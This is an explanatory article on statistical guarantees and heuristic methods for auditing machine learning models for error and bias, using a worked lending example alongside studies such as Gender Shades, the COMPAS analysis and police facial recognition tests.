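# Formal guarantees for auditing machine learning models for error and bias

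## What is a model audit, and what would a guarantee about it say?

A model audit is an examination of what a machine learning model does, usually by a party that did not build it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes auditing as the systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria fixed in advance, such as a law, an industry standard or the developer's own claims. The auditor may be a regulator, a hired consultant, a journalist or an academic. Legislators have begun to require audits. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year.

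For the most capable general-purpose AI systems, the word "audit" covers more. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits of whole companies, with access to training processes, governance records and staff interviews. But the guarantees that statisticians and computer scientists have proved mostly concern how often a single model that sorts cases into classes errs, and whether it treats groups of people differently.

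Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, observed that auditors had mostly worked ad hoc, usually by assembling a separate test set, which left unclear what an audit's result means. A formal guarantee addresses this with a theorem that bounds how far the auditor's conclusion can be from the truth, for a given number of cases and under stated assumptions.

### A lender's model

For example, a lender might use a model to decide on loan applications. The model is a function that takes an applicant's record (income, debts, credit history) and returns 1 for approval or 0 for refusal. Each applicant belongs to group A or group B. The model is meant to predict each applicant's label, which is 1 if the applicant would repay the loan and 0 otherwise. The lender is the provider, and a financial regulator is the auditor.

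Error and bias are averages over applicants, so the auditor has to specify which applicants count and how much. The auditor does this by choosing an audit distribution, which is a probability distribution over cases, such as everyone who applies to this lender in a year. Suppose the cases are the following 2,000 invented people, each equally likely.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
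| Would repay | 600 | 400 |
| Approved | 500 | 300 |
| Approved, would repay | 450 | 240 |
| Approved, would not repay | 50 | 60 |
| Refused, would repay | 150 | 160 |

The error rate is the probability that the decision and the label disagree. The model makes 200 mistakes in group A (50 bad loans and 150 needless refusals) and 220 in group B, for an overall error rate of 21%.

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups' approval rates, here 50% minus 30%, or 20 percentage points. In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026) define the gap on both the distribution and the audit set, which is the finite list of cases the auditor submits. The auditor can compute the gap on the audit set and wants to know the gap on the distribution.

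Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, introduced equalized odds, which requires the model to approve both groups at equal rates among people with the same label, here those who would repay and those who would not. The lender's model approves 75% of repayers in group A but only 60% in group B. Among non-repayers, it approves 12.5% in group A and 10% in group B. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, measure the violation as the larger of the two differences, which is 15 percentage points here. Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that requires equal approval rates only among repayers.

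Hardt, Price and Srebro objected to demographic parity for two reasons. A lender could choose borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and still pass if the approval rates matched. A perfect model can also fail. A lender that approved exactly the people who would repay would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a gap of 20 percentage points, which is as large as the flawed model's gap in the table.

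Calibration applies to models that give a score, such as an estimated chance of repayment. The score is calibrated within groups if it matches the repayment rate in each group, so that 80% of the people in each group who score 0.8 repay. In the table, 90% of the approved applicants in group A would repay and 80% of those in group B, so no single score for "approved" could be calibrated in both groups.

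A provider cannot in general satisfy all of these conditions at once. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers calibration within groups and two balance conditions, which require the average score to be the same in both groups for repayers and likewise for non-repayers. It proves that all three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, meaning equal shares of people who would repay. The lender's groups have base rates of 60% and 40%, so any imperfect score for them will fail at least one condition. A guarantee of "fairness" is therefore meaningless unless the auditor names the measure.

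The measures also differ in the data they need. Demographic parity requires only decisions and group membership, so an auditor can estimate it from queries and answers alone, which is why *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) concentrates on it. The error rate, equalized odds and calibration require labels. In lending, the label is whether a person repays, and the lender learns this only for people it lends to. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that leaving out the refused applicants makes the equal opportunity gap zero whatever the model does. Everyone who remains was approved, so the approval rate among repayers is 100% in both groups.

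### What the auditor has to work with

At the least, the auditor might receive labelled cases drawn at random from the past applications in the lender's files, each with the decision and the outcome. The auditor does not choose the cases.

Black-box access also lets the auditor choose the inputs. The auditor can invent an applicant, submit the record and see the decision, without seeing the model's code or weights (the numbers set during training). Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least this access. Neither the training data, nor a description of the training procedure, nor the model's architecture determines how the finished model behaves, since the same data can produce many different models.

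Some providers return an explanation with each decision, such as a counterfactual explanation, which is the most similar record that would have received the opposite decision. An auditor who has the model's weights can also inspect its computation. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls this white-box access. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the model's inner workings, and outside-the-box access covers documentation, training data and the provider's own test results.

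The provider may also send messages to support a claim about its model. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) describes a setting in which a prover (the provider) and a verifier (the auditor) exchange messages. The verifier does not have to trust the prover, and checks the messages against a small amount of its own data.

An auditor cannot answer every question by querying a model. Yadav and colleagues call a property testable if any two models that give the same output on every input must also have the same value for that property. For a fixed audit distribution, the error rate and the demographic parity gap meet this condition, but the lender's motives and development practices do not.

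### The form of a guarantee

Most of the guarantees in this field are variations on one sentence: with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε of the true value. In symbols,

Pr( |estimate − true value| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The true value is the measure computed over the whole audit distribution, such as the lender's 20-point gap. The tolerance ε is the largest estimation error that the guarantee allows. With ε = 0.03, an estimate of 0.19 places the true gap between 0.16 and 0.22. A smaller ε requires more cases, and with simple random sampling the number grows in proportion to 1/ε².

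The failure probability δ limits the chance that the auditor's random sample produces an estimate more than ε away from the true gap. Only the sample is random, since the model and its true gap are fixed. If δ = 0.05 and the auditor repeated the audit many times with fresh samples, at most about one repetition in twenty would miss by more than ε. This limit applies to each estimate separately, so an auditor who reports twenty measures at δ = 0.05 each may have to expect one miss among them. Cen and Alur also warn that reusing the same data across successive audits can invalidate the basic calculation.

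The guarantee depends on assumptions, and δ does not include the chance that they are false. A typical theorem assumes that the cases are drawn independently from the audit distribution, that the answers come from the model the lender actually uses, and that this model does not change after the audit.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues measured how inaccurate an audit can be when its assumption about the distribution is false. They trained a model on data from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then used data from other states to estimate the model's demographic parity gap between the sexes. The true gap in California was 0.01, and the estimates were off by about 0.13 on average. A larger sample from another state would only have given a more precise estimate of the gap in that state.

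Brundage and colleagues point out that a correct finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, and they want every audit finding to include its assumptions and the conditions under which it no longer holds.

### Hypothesis classes and VC dimension

Some guarantees also assume something about the model. A hypothesis class is a set of models that the audited model is assumed to belong to, or that the auditor compares it with. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) uses the first sense. Its regulator does not know the lending company's model but knows its hypothesis class. For example, the regulator may know that the model is a linear classifier, which approves a loan when a weighted sum of the features passes a cut-off.

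Such knowledge lets the auditor infer some of the model's answers without asking for them. Suppose the auditor knows that the lender approves everyone whose income reaches some threshold, but does not know the threshold. If the lender approves an applicant who earns $40,000, the auditor can infer that it approves everyone who earns more. If the model could be any function, the auditor could infer nothing about other applicants from that approval.

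The VC dimension d, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how flexible a class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Rules that approve everyone above a threshold on one feature, such as income, have d = 1. For any one applicant, some threshold gives approval and another gives refusal, but no threshold approves the applicant with the lower income and refuses the one with the higher income. Rules that separate approvals from refusals with a straight line on two features, such as income and debt, have d = 3.

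In the second sense, the class is the standard against which the model is judged. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a model with a 15% error rate, which could be superb or very poor depending on how well the best model in the class does. The number of labelled cases needed to estimate the model's own error rate does not depend on d. Estimating the best model's error rate is much harder when the class is large and complicated.

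### What theorists try to prove

The simplest goal of an audit is to estimate one number, such as the approval gap, to within ε. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) distinguishes this from work that only checks whether the number exceeds a limit.

Another aim is to detect any harmed subgroup in a large collection of subgroups. A lender's model can approve men and women at equal rates, and young and old people at equal rates, and still refuse most older women. An auditor who compares only men with women and young with old will miss this.

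A third line of work concerns whether an audit's result still holds after the model changes. A lender could pass its audit and then switch to a model that gives the same answers on the audited cases but treats other applicants worse. Yan and Zhang call an estimate manipulation-proof if it is within ε of the true value for every model in the hypothesis class that matches the answers given in the audit.

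In verification, the provider makes a claim, for example that its model's error rate is within one percentage point of the lowest in a class of models, and the auditor accepts or rejects it. Completeness means that the auditor accepts a true claim from an honest provider with high probability. Soundness means that the auditor rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the provider does. In the setting of Goldwasser and colleagues, soundness holds even if the provider has unlimited computing power. A good procedure needs both properties, because an auditor could achieve completeness alone by accepting every claim, or soundness alone by rejecting every claim.

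### Finding a fault and certifying its absence

Suppose the auditor suspects that the lender's model uses age, and submits two records that differ only in age. If the lender approves one and refuses the other, the pair proves that the model uses age, as long as both answers come from the real model. The proof doesn't require an audit distribution, a hypothesis class or δ.

If the decisions agree, the auditor has learned very little, because the next pair might differ. Yadav and colleagues therefore analyse testing many random pairs. About (1/ε)·log(1/δ) pairs suffice, or some 300 for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. If all 300 agree, the auditor can conclude that age changes the decision in at most 1% of pairs, but not that it never does. Under their definition, a successful auditor must flag the model with probability at least 1 − δ if more than a fraction ε of pairs differ, and must never flag it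 if none do. The definition requires nothing when the fraction is between zero and ε, because no finite number of queries could support a guarantee there.

Knowing the hypothesis class can remove the difficulty. If the model is linear, a record differs from the nearest record with the opposite decision only in the direction of the model's weights. If both records have the same age, the weight on age is zero and the model ignores age everywhere. A single query that returns this nearest record as a counterfactual explanation then certifies that the model does not have the fault, provided that the model is linear and the lender's explanation is truthful.

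For a rate such as the demographic parity gap, no single case can prove compliance or a violation. Certifying compliance and finding a violation then differ in what the auditor presumes at the start. Cen and Alur treat the audit as a hypothesis test, in which the auditor starts with a presumption, the null hypothesis, and abandons it only on strong evidence. If the auditor presumes compliance, a test that finds no violation does not certify it, because a sample that is too small can give the same result. To certify compliance, the auditor must presume a violation and refute it. Suppose the law allows a gap of 10 points and the tolerance is 3. An estimate of 6 points refutes the presumption of a violation, an estimate of 20 refutes the presumption of compliance, and an estimate of 11 refutes neither. No estimate of this kind can show that the gap is exactly zero.

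The rules under Local Law 144 require enough data for a "statistically significant" audit but do not say whether the audit should presume compliance or non-compliance. If it presumes compliance, an unbiased hiring tool can never properly get a significant result in its favour. Cen and Alur add that employers would then have a reason to release as little historical data as possible, because the auditor would bear the burden of proof.

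## Which heuristic methods do auditors use, and what can each one show?

A heuristic method is a procedure that often finds error or bias but has no proven limit on what it misses. Auditors compare error rates between groups, alter one detail of a record, search for clusters of mistakes, study explanations of decisions, test the model on standard sets of questions, or try to provoke bad behaviour. Any of these can establish that a fault exists in the cases examined, but showing how far the finding extends beyond those cases is much harder.

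### Error rates broken down by group

The simplest method is to collect labelled cases, run the model on them and compute the error rate for each group. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) did this for three commercial programs, sold by Microsoft, IBM and Face++, that classify faces as male or female. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist graded their skin types. The programs classified 87.9% to 93.7% of all the faces correctly, but their error rates were 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

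The pattern was the same in the 437 South African photographs, which were of comparable resolution and included both lighter and darker faces. This suggests that the difference did not arise because the European photographs tended to be sharper than the African ones. The audit does not identify the cause, though Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that darker skin may go along with facial shapes or styles of presentation that were rare in the training data. The audit also does not bound the error rate on other kinds of photograph. The parliamentary portraits were posed and evenly framed, and the researchers expected more errors on everyday pictures.

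In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them to later criminal records, with two years of follow-up for 7,214 defendants. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who reoffended, it had rated 28% of black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

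Northpointe, the company that produced COMPAS, disputed the analysis, according to Privacy International's *ProPublica analysis finds bias in COMPAS criminal justice risk scoring system*. The groups differed little on another measure, the share of defendants rated medium or high risk who reoffended, which was 63% for black defendants and 59% for white defendants. Overall, 51% of the black defendants and 39% of the white defendants in ProPublica's data reoffended. Because these base rates differ, the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues implies that any imperfect score would have shown a disparity on some measure. ProPublica found a real disparity on one measure, but no one could determine from the numbers alone whether it was the right measure.

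The labels were also imperfect. ProPublica checked a random sample of 400 cases and found errors in 3.75% of the matches between scores and criminal records. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) later reported an important error in the datasets ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used the same basic method to audit the program that British police use to compare a photograph of an unknown person with a national database of custody images. The laboratory used photographs of 401 people recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 images. It ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the database, so any match was false. The program returns a match only if its similarity score exceeds a threshold, and the false match rates depended heavily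 on the threshold the laboratory chose.

| Threshold | Correct match found (all groups) | False matches: Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |

The zeros in the top row are weaker evidence than 3,914 searches might suggest, because the searches used about ten photographs of each person and only 60 of the people were Black women. If one Black woman in twenty were prone to false matches at a threshold of 0.90, a random group of 60 would still include no such women about 5% of the time. A confidence interval can express this uncertainty, but it assumes a random sample, and actors and cadets are not a random sample of the people whose faces police search for.

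### Paired tests

Members of Group B might be approved less often because the lender's model penalises membership in the group, or because they apply with larger debts. The auditor can separate these explanations with a paired test, like the comparison of two loan records that differed only in age. Social scientists have used such tests on employers and landlords for at least fifty years, and call them correspondence experiments.

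In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) tested eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. They obtained real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district and kept the 801 that included both a résumé and a video interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four races and two genders, by changing names, pronouns and titles and masking details that might contradict the changes. The models then rated the candidates from 1 to 5.

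The models rated women moderately higher than men. They generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones, although the differences were smaller for Mistral's models. The pattern persisted in GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the instructions, left out the interviews, or replaced the district's name with that of a mostly white district in West Virginia. A plain comparison of the real applicants had been much less informative. It favoured Black and Hispanic applicants if only a rating of 5 counted as a success, and white applicants if a 4 was enough.

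A paired test covers only the details the auditor changes. A program that deleted every name before rating candidates would pass a test that varied names. But Gaebler and colleagues predicted race and gender quite accurately from applications without names, pronouns or other obvious signs, so such a program could still penalise a group. They also caution against generalising from their result, because other studies of language models had found disparities in the opposite direction.

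*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) applied the method to investment decisions. Models from five providers read a startup's pitch and decided whether to invest and how much, while Facchini varied the founder's name and university. The study made 248,400 queries between September 2025 and October 2026. Founders from elite universities received more money in all sixteen runs that used the standard pitch.

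The study also shows how easily an auditor can overstate a sample's size. Facchini sent 5,400 queries to the same dated version of GPT-4.1 on two occasions, a year apart. In the first run, founders with French names received more than those with white American names, by 0.30 standard deviations. In the second, the difference was zero. If every answer counts as a separate case, this change is highly significant (p < 0.001, meaning that chance alone would produce a change this large less than once in a thousand times). But the answers concerned only 36 names, six for each origin. When Facchini treated the name as the unit, the p-value rose to 0.131, too high to establish this particular change. Repeating the queries with the same names would not have helped much. A joint test of all nine effects in the study did show that the overall pattern had changed (p = 0.005), so the first audit no longer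 described the model a year later.

### Searching for slices with high error

Group comparisons and paired tests both require the auditor to choose the groups in advance, but the lender's model might fail on a group nobody thought of, such as self-employed applicants who recently moved house. Slice discovery methods search for such groups automatically. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a subset of cases on which the model's average loss, a measure of error, exceeds the overall average by a chosen margin. The subset should also be coherent enough for a person to interpret. With a margin of 10 percentage points, a slice of the lender's cases would need an error rate above 31%. The search requires labelled cases that the provider did not use for training, because a deep learning model often makes almost no mistakes on its training data.

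Most methods represent each case as a point in a space where similar cases lie close together, and look for regions, or slices, with many mistakes. *Domino* (2022) uses a space shared by images and text, so it can describe each slice in words, and it needs only black-box access. In *CB-SLICE* (2026), Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues object that such descriptions come from a separate language model and may not reflect why the audited model fails.

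Their own method works on models that first predict concepts a person can understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and use these to predict a diagnosis. It changes the predicted concepts one at a time to find those that most affect the diagnosis. It then groups the model's mistakes by how confident the model was about these concepts, and describes each group by the concepts that most determine which mistakes belong to it. This ties the explanation to the model's computation, but auditors can use the method only on models built this way, and only if they have access to the predicted concepts.

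Konforti and colleagues warn that some slices reflect noise instead of a systematic fault, so the auditor still has to check each one. They rank slices by how consistent the mistakes are and how similar the cases are. Their method groups only the mistakes, so the auditor also has to count the correct diagnoses for similar patients. Thirty wrong diagnoses on dark skin would be alarming among 40 such patients but not among 4,000.

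The number of slices also does not equal the number of faults. *HiBug2* (2025) found that repairing a model's performance on one slice also improved it on overlapping slices. It found no standard way to evaluate these methods, because nobody has a complete list of a real model's error slices to compare the results against.

### Explanations of decisions

Auditors use explanation methods to try to identify which features led to a decision. SHAP, a widely used tool based on game theory, takes the difference between one decision and the average decision and divides it among the features. Suppose the lender's model approves only applicants with both a high income and low debts. Half of all applicants have a high income, half have low debts, and the two are independent, so the average approval rate is 25%.

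If the auditor fixes an approved applicant's income and draws the debts at random, the expected approval rate rises from 25% to 50%. Fixing the applicant's low debts as well raises it to 100%. In this order, income accounts for 25 percentage points and debts for 50. In the opposite order, income accounts for 50 and debts for 25. SHAP averages over both orders and assigns 37.5 points to each feature.

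Group membership receives zero credit because the model does not use it. But suppose 70% of group A and only 30% of group B have low debts, while incomes are alike in both groups. The model then approves 35% of group A and 15% of group B, a demographic parity gap of 20 points. A correct explanation can therefore fail to reveal a large gap. Another version of SHAP, which draws the unknown features from applicants similar to this one, would give group membership some credit even though the model ignores it. The auditor therefore has to know which version produced the numbers. A provider that supplies the explanations may also falsify them.

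In a related approach, auditors fit a simple model to the hidden model's outputs and interpret the simple one. ProPublica fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to the COMPAS scores. It found that black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a medium or high score, after adjusting for earlier crimes, later reoffending, age and gender.

This figure depends on the form of the regression, which divided age into only three bands. If COMPAS gave higher scores to younger people within a band, and the black defendants in that band were younger on average, the regression would attribute part of the effect of age to race. More data would not correct this, because the regression would still treat everyone in a band as the same age.

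### Benchmarks and red teaming

Auditors of language models often use bias benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. In one common design, the auditor describes two people from different groups and asks the model which of them did something discreditable, without giving enough information to tell. The correct answer is that it can't be determined, and the score measures how often the model instead picks the person who fits a stereotype. Because every model gets the same questions, auditors can easily compare models.

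However, the questions are not a random sample of what users ask, so the score does not estimate a rate in actual use. The size of a bias can also vary between tasks. When Facchini tried six pitches from different industries, an elite university gave an advantage in 35 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, but for five of the six models the largest advantage was between 1.6 and 2.7 times the smallest. (The pitches always ran in the same order, so part of this variation may have arisen during the runs.) A model can also avoid the behaviour that a test measures without becoming fairer. Facchini describes earlier work in which GPT models avoided ranking women and minority founders last but did not make them more likely to win.

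In red teaming, people or AI agents try to make a system misbehave, adapting each attempt to the system's previous outputs. A tester of the lender's model might start with a refused applicant close to the cut-off, then change the postcode and the job title until the decision flips. To test a language model, one AI agent can write prompts while another grades the replies, which allows thousands of attempts at little cost.

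If others can reproduce a successful attempt to make the model fail, that proves the failure is possible. The success rate is much harder to interpret. If 40 of 1,000 attempts succeed, the 4% reflects the testers' skill as well as the model's weaknesses, since they chose the attempts that seemed most likely to work. The rate might be far lower for ordinary users and far higher for a better team. An automated grader also makes mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless replies, about 20 of the 40 reported successes could be false alarms.

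### When a search finds nothing

Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that the lender's model wrongly refuses almost all applicants of one unusual kind. A red team searches for a week and reports that it found nothing. The same report should lower the regulator's estimate to about 5% if the team would find such a fault 95% of the time, but only to about 47% if the team would find it 10% of the time.

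A search's power is its chance of finding a fault that exists. The auditor can calculate this for random queries. If the unusual applicants make up 0.2% of the audit distribution, 300 random queries have about a 45% chance of including at least one of them. No such formula exists for a red team or a slice discovery method. The auditor can plant known faults in test models and count how many the search finds, but natural faults may be harder to find. Power also depends on the size of the fault. *Domino* leaves better detection of weak slices to future work.

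A search can also find faults that do not exist. Suppose the lender's model has the same 21% error rate for every kind of applicant, and the auditor examines 1,000 slices of 50 applicants each. By chance alone, about ten of these slices will show an error rate of 36% or more. An auditor who reports only those ten will wrongly suggest that the model is less accurate for those kinds of applicants.

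Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence when they make more comparisons. Facchini used the Holm correction. With twelve comparisons and the usual limit of 0.05, it requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/12, the next below 0.05/11, and so on until one fails. The National Physical Laboratory made no correction, noting that stricter limits can hide real differences. If the Holm correction were applied to its twelve main comparisons, the overall difference in false matches between women and men (p = 0.025) would no longer be statistically significant, but the much larger difference between Black women and Black men (p < 0.001) still would be.

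Many heuristic audits also lack a defined population, and without one a rate has no fixed meaning. For example, Black women made up 37% of the people whom the police software wrongly returned as its best match at a threshold of 0.70, when each combination of ethnicity and gender supplied an equal share of the search photographs. With the same program, the share fell to 15% when the laboratory reweighted the searches to match the population of England and Wales, and to 9% with the mix of people whom police arrest.

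### Why auditors use heuristics

Heuristic tests can find serious faults with little data. The tests of the police software required photographs of only 401 people, while police run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). After the tests, the Home Office bought a different algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. Neither step required a bound on the faults that the laboratory might have missed.

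Finding bias does not ensure that anyone fixes it, though. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. They reversed the decision the next month, after forces complained that the share of searches with a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

Heuristics can also reveal problems that the provider did not think to specify. Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic auditing*, point out that testing a system against its developers' own definition of quality cannot expose blind spots in the design. Auditors can devise their own tests for these blind spots, but the results are then harder to compare between audits.

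Finally, a heuristic can turn a vague concern into a question precise enough for a formal test. After the laboratory's tests, an auditor could ask how often the police software returns a false match for Black women, at the threshold police use and on the photographs they submit. The lender's auditor could do the same with an automated search by searching one half of the data, choosing the worst slice, and measuring its error rate on the other half. If the slice was one of the ten that looked bad by chance, its error rate should fall back to about 21%. This is a single comparison, however many slices the search examined, because the auditor chose the slice before looking at the second half.

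## What can an auditor conclude from a random sample?

An auditor who has chosen one measure and can draw cases at random from the audit distribution can bound the error of an estimate without knowing anything about the model. The same bound applies to an income threshold and to a neural network with billions of weights, because it depends only on the number of cases and the range of values each case can take.

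### How many applicants the lender's auditor needs

The basic tool is Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963. For n independent values between 0 and 1 with the same true average,

Pr( |sample average − true average| ≥ t ) ≤ 2·exp(−2nt²).

A loan decision is 0 or 1, so the inequality applies to the approval rate in each group. If both estimates are within ε/2 of the truth, the estimated demographic parity gap is within ε. The auditor also gives each group half of the failure probability, so that the chance of a miss in either group is at most δ. Setting 2·exp(−2n(ε/2)²) equal to δ/2 and solving for n gives

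n = (2/ε²)·ln(4/δ).

At a failure probability of δ = 0.05, a tolerance of 0.05 requires 3,506 applicants from each group, and a tolerance of 0.01 requires 87,641. A tolerance five times smaller needs 25 times as many applicants because the typical error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. Making δ fifty times smaller, from 0.05 to 0.001, less than doubles the number needed at a tolerance of 0.05, from 3,506 to 6,636 per group.

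This derivation is simple, but it gives a larger sample size than necessary. Applying Hoeffding's inequality once, to the difference between the two averages, gives n = ln(2/δ)/ε², which is less than half as large. The usual large-sample formula gives a smaller one still, because it uses the actual variability of the decisions, but it is only an approximation.

| Method (δ = 0.05) | Per group, tolerance 0.05 | Per group, tolerance 0.01 |
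|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, each group separately | 3,506 | 87,641 |
| Hoeffding, on the difference | 1,476 | 36,889 |
| Large-sample formula, approval rates of 50% and 30% | about 700 | about 17,700 |

(If the lender really had only 2,000 applicants, the auditor could submit all of them and count. The bounds matter when there are too many to check.)

Auditing a small group can require a very large sample. If group B makes up 2% of applicants and the auditor samples from the whole pool, finding 3,506 members of group B takes about 175,000 draws. An auditor who knows each person's group in advance can sample the groups separately, but a group may not have enough members. With 200 people from group B, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees the estimate of that group's approval rate only to within 9.6 percentage points, and sampling more applicants from group A does not narrow that margin. Equal opportunity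 requires even more data because it considers only applicants who would repay. If 40% of group B would repay, the auditor needs about 8,800 of its applicants, with their repayment outcomes, to find 3,506 who would.

None of these numbers accounts for the error from sampling the wrong population. Suppose the lender supplies only online applications, but a quarter of group B applies at branches, where the model approves 10% of them. Group B's overall approval rate is 30%, but its online rate is about 37%. If group A's rate is 50% both online and at branches, the estimated gap will approach about 13 points as the auditor samples more online applicants, although the true gap is 20 points.

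### Rare errors

For very rare errors, the auditor can get a much tighter bound than Hoeffding's. Suppose the auditor submits 3,000 independent cases and finds no serious errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^3000, which is about 5% when p is 0.1%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one error more than 95% of the time, so 0.1% is a 95% upper bound. In general, if n cases contain no errors, the bound is about 3/n. Hoeffding's inequality gives only 2.2% for the same data, because it also has to hold for error rates near one half, where sample results vary much more.

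The number of cases needed to bound the rate of rare errors thus grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². Still, lowering the bound to 0.01% takes about 30,000 cases without an error, and no finite number of cases brings it to zero. If the lender handles a million applications a year, an upper bound of 0.1% is compatible with 1,000 serious errors a year. A single error among the 3,000 cases would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

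The large-sample formula estimates the margin of error as 1.96·√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed error rate and n is the sample size. It fails when the auditor observes no errors, because the margin is then zero, as if the auditor had proved that the model never errs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) examined this formula in *Position* because evaluators of language models often use it on small test sets. They simulated models with known accuracy and counted how often the interval contained the true value. With 100 questions, intervals meant to contain it 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time.

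Better intervals are easy to compute. The Clopper–Pearson interval is calculated from the probabilities of each possible number of errors, and its coverage never falls below the stated level. Bowyer and colleagues prefer the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, because Clopper–Pearson intervals tend to be wider than necessary. But the Wilson interval is approximate, so an auditor who needs a guarantee for every possible error rate has reason to accept the wider Clopper–Pearson interval.

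These calculations also require the cases to be independent. If the 3,000 cases were ten photographs each of 300 people, and the model's errors depended entirely on who was in the photograph, the upper bound would be 1% instead of 0.1%. Statisticians have a standard correction for such clusters, but when Bowyer and colleagues tried it on small simulated test sets, the intervals still had the wrong coverage. They recommend Bayesian models that represent the clusters explicitly, but these models add assumptions about how the clusters vary.

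### Testing by betting

The sample sizes above also assume that the auditor fixes n in advance. A regulator who monitors a lender would rather look at the data as they arrive and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Ordinary tests are invalid when used this way. If the auditor tests ten separate batches of decisions from a fair model, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%.

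Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, avoid the problem by turning the audit into a game. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets that the model treats the groups differently. Each round has four steps:

1. The gambler chooses a stake λ between −1/2 and 1/2, using only the results of earlier rounds. A positive stake is a bet that group A does better.
2. The auditor draws one applicant from each group and records the decisions Y_A and Y_B, each 1 or 0.
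3. The auditor multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1 + λ(Y_A − Y_B).
4. If the wealth has reached 1/δ, which is $20 for δ = 0.05, the auditor stops and reports a gap.

With λ = 0.4, the gambler's wealth rises by 40% if the model approves only the applicant from group A, falls by 40% if it approves only the one from group B, and otherwise stays the same. If the two groups have equal approval rates, the gain and the loss are equally likely, so the gambler's expected wealth remains $1 whatever stakes they choose.

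By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches $20 is then at most 5%. Suppose the gambler stops on reaching $20. In a fair game, no rule for when to stop can raise the expected wealth above $1. But if the gambler reached $20 more than 5% of the time, the expected wealth would be more than $1, because wealth can't be negative. Since the 5% limit covers the whole audit, the auditor may check the wealth after every round and stop at any time.

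At the lender's approval rates of 50% and 30%, the model approves only the applicant from group A in 35% of random pairs, and only the one from group B in 15%. With the best constant stake, 0.4, the gambler's wealth grows by about 4% a round in the long run and reaches $20 after roughly 73 rounds. The gambler doesn't know the best stake at the start, so a real test takes longer. Chugg and colleagues use a method called Online Newton Step, which starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it based on what would have paid in earlier rounds.

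The expected number of rounds is provably at most a constant times (1/Δ²)·ln(1/(Δ²δ)), where Δ is the true gap. A larger gap therefore tends to trigger an earlier alarm, and the auditor does not need to know its size beforehand. The test needs far fewer applicants than the 3,506 per group above because it only detects that a gap exists, without measuring it to within five points. As with any test whose null hypothesis is compliance, low wealth does not show that the model is fair.

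A regulator may care only about gaps above some limit, such as 10 points. The auditor can run two games, one for each direction of bias, and subtract 0.10 from the difference in decisions before each bet pays out. To keep the overall false alarm rate at 5%, the auditor stops when either game turns $1 into $40. The expected duration depends on how far the gap exceeds the limit, so a 20-point gap takes about as long to detect as a 10-point gap would without the limit.

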